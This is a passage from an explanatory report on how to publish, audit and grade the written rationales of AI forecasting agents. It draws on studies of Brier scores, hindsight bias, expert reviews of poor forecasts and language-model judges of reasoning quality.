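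The operator can word the rationale after settling on the number, and check that the rationale for a 60% forecast doesn't call the event almost certain. The number should stay beside the words, because people interpret "likely" differently. The rationale should also avoid saying that the system is "confident" in a forecast of 41%, because readers could take this to mean that the event is likely, or that more research would probably leave the forecast near 41%. Giving the range of forecasts from separate runs is clearer, although the effect on readers is untested here.

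Writing down reasons against an answer can reduce the writer's overconfidence, but reading someone else's list may not have the same effect. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested ways of helping people check factual claims. Some people received source passages, some an explanation, and some a contrastive explanation, which argues both sides. People with either kind of explanation were less confident than those with source passages, whether they were right or wrong. People who had help were still too confident in their wrong judgements.

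Reasons against a forecast are worth publishing because they give readers something specific to check. For example, "The company has hired replacement drivers, which could encourage it to resist the union's demands" is more useful than "unexpected developments remain possible". But a publisher shouldn't claim that a two-sided rationale makes readers better calibrated. Schoenegger and colleagues told their superforecasting assistant to give both sides, but their experiment did not test the effect of this separately from the rest of the assistant's advice.

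The people in the bills example had no record of past accuracy. Knowing that 60 of the last 100 predictions had been right would have given them a reason to lower their confidence from 80%. For probability forecasts, the record should cover similar questions and similar probabilities, as in "Of our 200 forecasts between 35% and 45%, 83 came true".

People may not use a track record well. According to the research that Gönül and colleagues review, people judge an adviser's reputation after only a few trials, and a good reputation is easier to lose than to regain. In two earlier experiments, one of which involved forecasting, students paid for accuracy kept ignoring a computer's good advice even when they could see that it was outperforming them. Marusich and colleagues gave participants regular feedback on their decisions, but explanations still increased their reliance on wrong predictions.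 None of these experiments compared the same rationale with and without a track record.

A publisher can test how its own readers respond to a rationale and a track record. It could ask visitors for their own probability, show each one at random the forecast alone, the forecast with a rationale, the forecast with a track record, or the forecast with both, and then ask for their probability again. If it used questions that have already resolved, it would get results immediately, as long as the readers don't know the outcomes.

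The publisher should separately analyse the questions where the system's forecast was worse than the reader's first estimate. If the system usually forecasts better than its readers, anything that makes them follow it will improve their average score, even if they also follow its worst forecasts. A good rationale would lead readers to shift their estimates less towards the forecast on those questions than on the others.

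## Learning from published reasoning once the outcome is known

A forecast can turn out badly even when its rationale contains no mistake. Yang and colleagues describe two models that forecast a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal from the same articles and market prices. GPT-4o put a draw at 20% and a Real Madrid win at 70%, because Real Madrid had line-up problems and a new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the same problems but gave more weight to Al Hilal's missing striker, and put a draw at 13% and a Real Madrid win at 79%.

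A draw would have made GPT-4o's rationale look better, but it would have favoured that model's forecast over Gemini's by only 20 to 13, or about 1.5 to 1. A Real Madrid win would have favoured Gemini's forecast by 79 to 70. Neither result would be much evidence of which model had judged the line-up problems correctly.

The worse forecaster can score better most of the time. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, an event has a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. But in the 60% of cases where the event happens, Bob scores a perfect 0 and Alice scores 0.16. After ten such separate questions, Bob would still be ahead about 5% of the time.

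People who know an outcome also tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Someone who knows that Nigeria's lecturers did not strike again will easily spot the signs of compromise and wonder how the agent missed them. A dated rationale, a search log and saved pages limit this bias by letting a reviewer check whether those signs were visible at the time. Asking forecasters about their reasoning afterwards is a poor substitute for these records. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) notes that people's later accounts may not match even what they wrote at the time.

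A published record reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, because knowing the outcome still affects how a reviewer reads the record. A publisher can reduce the bias further by having someone grade each rationale before the question resolves, then comparing the grades with the results over many questions.

### An audit of 130 poor forecasts

Liptay and colleagues used Bench to the Future 2, their benchmark of 1,417 questions, to measure accuracy and to look for reasoning errors. They asked expert human forecasters to read 130 of the worst forecasts by their Claude Opus 4.6 agent and look for serious errors of judgement that an expert would be unlikely to make. To exclude one-off slips, the researchers ran the agent again and kept only the errors it made both times.

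The experts found such errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts and judged most of the 130 to be of high quality. So about four in five had no such error, even though these were among the agent's worst forecasts. Some were probably reasonable forecasts that scored badly because an unlikely outcome occurred. For example, a well-judged 5% forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.90 if the event happens.

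Because of such bad luck, the researchers chose only about half the sample by score alone, taking it from the agent's least accurate 5% of forecasts. The other half came from the 5% on which the agent did worst compared with FutureSearch's own, more accurate system. That system didn't know the outcomes either, so where it did much better than the agent, a better forecast was probably achievable, and the system's rationale may show how.

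This comparison reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it, because the researchers needed the outcomes to work out which forecaster had done worse. For example, the agent gave a Brazilian bill a 30% chance of passing, and FutureSearch's system gave it 70%. The bill passed, but if it had failed, the same disagreement would have counted against FutureSearch's system. A stricter audit would select the largest disagreements regardless of outcome and ask experts which rationale was better without telling them what happened.

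Some of the errors were in how the agent handled probabilities. It sometimes showed that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too, as if the low chance of a war made a border clash unlikely. It sometimes relied on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process that produced them. It also sometimes analysed a question well and then moved to a more cautious probability.

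Other errors concerned people and institutions. The agent misjudged whether political and business leaders would do what they had said, as with the Nigerian strike threat, or failed to understand their main incentives, as with the Brazilian bill. That bill set out a national policy on the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials), and the lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote in 2025 without holding one. The agent emphasised this history and complaints from industry, but gave little weight to the finance minister's statement that the bill was a priority, or to its own evidence that a later agreement was meant to settle the complaints.

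The agent never looked into why the government might want the bill passed at that time. The house approved it 12 days before the opening of COP30, the United Nations climate summit, which Brazil hosted. FutureSearch's system had described the summit as "an exceptionally strong political catalyst". The agent ran 17 searches about the bill's number and progress, but none mentioned the summit or the climate.

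Most of the benchmark's questions concern geopolitics, policy and economics, so errors about leaders may be common partly because the agent had many chances to make them. The audit also has no comparison group of good forecasts. If experts found the same errors just as often in those, the errors would do little to explain the bad forecasts. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

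### What accurate forecasters write

The same researchers also compared the rationales of all the systems, good forecasts included. They used CHAMPS KNOW, a ten-part checklist that the Good Judgment Project developed to train human forecasters. In a randomised trial, the training improved people's accuracy by 6–12%. For each rationale, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the ten themes by prominence. This table gives the share of rationales in which a theme ranked among the top three, along with each system's Brier score:

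| Theme | FutureSearch's system | Claude Opus 4.6 agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | GPT-5.4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the forecast could fail | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Comparison with similar past cases | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Searching for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
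| Brier score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The most accurate system discussed how it could be wrong far more prominently than the others. In an example from Schwarz (2026), *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, the system put an 84% chance on Congress passing a temporary spending bill that would run past 21 November, then listed ways this could fail, including a government shutdown that lasted through December. Schwarz adds up the shares for three such themes and concludes that the system's rationales focus on them 61% of the time. The true share may be lower, because a rationale with two of these themes in its top three can be counted twice.

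The difference may come from format. Liptay and colleagues caution that their system's rationales had a designed structure, while the other agents had no set format. According to Schwarz, that structure includes a section called "Strongest Arguments for No". Like the two scenarios that Metaculus requires from its bots, this list appears whether or not it affects the forecast. A prominent list also takes one of the top three places from another theme. The search theme may have been displaced in this way, and the human experts thought the comparison was unrealistic for that theme.

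The other three agents' results give the theory little support. The Gemini agent discussed possible failure less often than the GPT-5.4 agent but was more accurate. FutureSearch's system also had other advantages. A simple average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, so averaging alone could explain nearly half of the system's lead over the Claude agent.

Schwarz accepts that nobody has shown cause and effect. A direct test would be to give the Claude agent the same template and check whether its Brier score improved. But Liptay and colleagues warn that telling an agent to consider something does not ensure that it does.

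Research on human forecasters has more data and fewer problems with format. In their 2022 study, Karvetski and colleagues used software to measure features of rationales from several tournaments. They illustrate one feature, comparison with past events, with a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017, which is a start towards working out how often such launches happen. The best forecasters made this kind of comparison more often. They also wrote more about the past and did more to weigh opposing views.

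Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, changed other forecasters' rationales in the same direction. The software identified comparisons by words such as "last", "average" and "year", so it did not measure how good the comparisons were.

Language models can judge more of a rationale's meaning. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) defined 60 patterns of reasoning in plain English, such as using past data or oversimplifying a complex situation. GPT-4o scored 55,463 rationales from a 2011–2015 tournament on each pattern, and a statistical model combined each rationale's 60 scores into one.

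The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, measured against the median of recent forecasts by other people, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Its correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy over a season was 0.51, or about 26% of the variation. Written reasoning is a much better guide to a forecaster's average accuracy than to the accuracy of a single forecast because averaging over at least ten questions cancels out much of the luck in individual outcomes.

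The score was better at identifying forecasters who would do badly than those who would do best. A publisher could therefore use it to decide which rationales to review again, but not to identify the best forecaster. When a forecaster had a record from the previous year, that record predicted their accuracy better than the score did.

Human ratings of the same rationales were less useful. On a subset rated by both people and the language model, human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. People rated longer rationales higher, although length had almost no relationship with forecast accuracy. In a second dataset, collected after GPT-4o's training data ended, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model's score did, but they were much worse at predicting the accuracy of forecasters.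 The model's correlations were only slightly lower in this dataset, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so it was probably not relying on memorised outcomes.

These results may not carry over to rationales written by AI systems. A person who mentions past frequencies has usually made the effort to look them up, and may do so on other questions too, but a language model will mention them whenever it is prompted to. Comparison with past cases helps to distinguish good human forecasters, but in the table above it hardly separates FutureSearch's system from the Gemini agent. A publisher would have to test the 60 patterns on AI rationales with known outcomes before using them to screen new rationales.

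### Grading AI reasoning with a language model

Cao and colleagues used a language model as a judge to review the individual factors in AuditForecast's calculations on questions about whether a share price would end within or beyond a certain range. The judge received the question, the outcome and the agent's full calculation, and searched the web to reconstruct what had happened between the forecast and the resolution. It then assessed whether each factor had moved the forecast in the right direction and by a suitable amount, and looked for important factors that the agent had missed.

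According to the judge, 73% of the factors had the right direction and 66% had a suitable size. The agent also captured 74% of the relevant factors it could have known about at the time.

Even perfect factors might not score 100% on direction. Suppose an agent starts from 50% and correctly applies an odds multiplier of 1.5, which raises the forecast to 60%. The event will not happen four times in ten, and a judge who went by the outcome would call the factor wrong in those cases. Cao and colleagues told their judge to consider what each factor did to the price, which is fairer, but it is hard to separate the effect of a share buyback from everything else that moved the share price that day. It is even harder to judge the size of a multiplier from one event, and the instructions let the judge decline to do so.

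The figure for missed factors has a different weakness. A judge who has read why the market rose will find it easy to say what the agent should have noticed. Under the instructions, the judge must check whether the evidence was available at the time, which reduces this problem, but not whether its importance was clear. Cao and colleagues don't describe any human check of these verdicts.

One of their findings depends much less on hindsight. In forecasts for share prices on 22 April 2026, the agent treated news about an Iranian ceasefire as a factor only about half the time, though its search summaries often mentioned the news. A reviewer could have noticed this inconsistency before the market closed. The researchers also found that in 92% of the share-price forecasts, the agent calculated the base probability with the same kind of formula, but took the volatility figure sometimes from option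 prices, sometimes from past price movements and sometimes from both. A publisher can run checks like these on the day of the forecast, without knowing the outcome or judging the role of luck.

Yang and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 4 grade prose rationales from 1 to 5 on their choice of sources, their use of evidence, how well they combined that evidence, how well the probability followed from the reasoning, and how they dealt with uncertainty. Human raters scored 170 of the rationales without seeing Claude's scores, and differed from it by 0.42 points on average. Most models' average scores were between 3 and 4, so two careless raters who stayed near the middle of the scale would also have agreed fairly well.

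Models with higher reasoning scores were generally more accurate. The published figures for the 11 graded models give a rank correlation of about 0.89 between reasoning and accuracy. GPT-5 at high effort had the best average reasoning score (3.88) and the best Brier score (0.184), and Llama 4 Scout had the worst of both (2.68 and 0.219). One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a higher reasoning score than Grok 4 but less accurate forecasts.

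This comparison is between models, and a more capable model may write and forecast better without one causing the other. It doesn't show that a model's well-graded forecasts are more accurate than its badly graded ones, which readers need to know when deciding whether to trust a particular forecast. A publisher with a few hundred resolved forecasts could check this by comparing grades with Brier scores within one system.

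The graded text also may not have produced the forecasts. Yang and colleagues used a special prompt to get reasoning detailed enough to grade. The prompt made no significant difference to any model's accuracy, and they suggest that it mainly produced a structured summary. A judge may therefore have been grading how well each model could explain a forecast it would have made anyway.

### Whether the error caused the bad forecast

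Every audit of this kind assumes that the published rationale reflects how the model reached its forecast. An error in the rationale caused a bad forecast only if the reasoning containing it influenced the number. In the mayor example, correcting the argument about the council would have left the forecast at 12%.

An auditor who read only the first run on the Brazilian bill could easily misdiagnose the error. That run missed the climate summit and forecast 30%, so the auditor would conclude that the omission caused the low forecast. But in the second run, the agent found information about the summit and still forecast only 35%. Missing the summit was a gap in the first run's research, but it probably doesn't explain most of the error. The agent's heavy reliance on the bill's slow history would have kept the forecast low either way. Telling the agent to search for upcoming summits might therefore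 help very little.

Final rationales may also not show where an error began. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only the final rationales when it ranked their themes, and Liptay and colleagues note that the experts learned more from the full record of searches, pages and thoughts. With that record, an auditor can tell whether an agent never found a fact, found it and forgot it, or considered it but gave it too little weight, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

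An operator can test a diagnosis by correcting the supposed error and running the forecast again. For the first Brazilian run, this would mean adding an article about the summit, published before the vote, to the saved pages and repeating only the final judgement. As with evidence removal, the operator should also rerun the original pages for comparison. If the average forecast rose from 30% to 60% over several runs, the missing fact mattered. If it rose only to 33%, the operator should look for another cause.

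A correction that works on one old question may not help with new ones. After seeing the Brazilian result, an operator could tell the agent to give more weight to political deadlines, and the forecast for that bill would improve. The same instruction could make the agent's forecasts too confident for every other bill with a summit or an election ahead. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their more accurate system may be overfitted in this way to the questions they used. The operator should therefore write down the proposed change, apply it to questions that were not used in the audit, and keep it only if the average Brier score improves.
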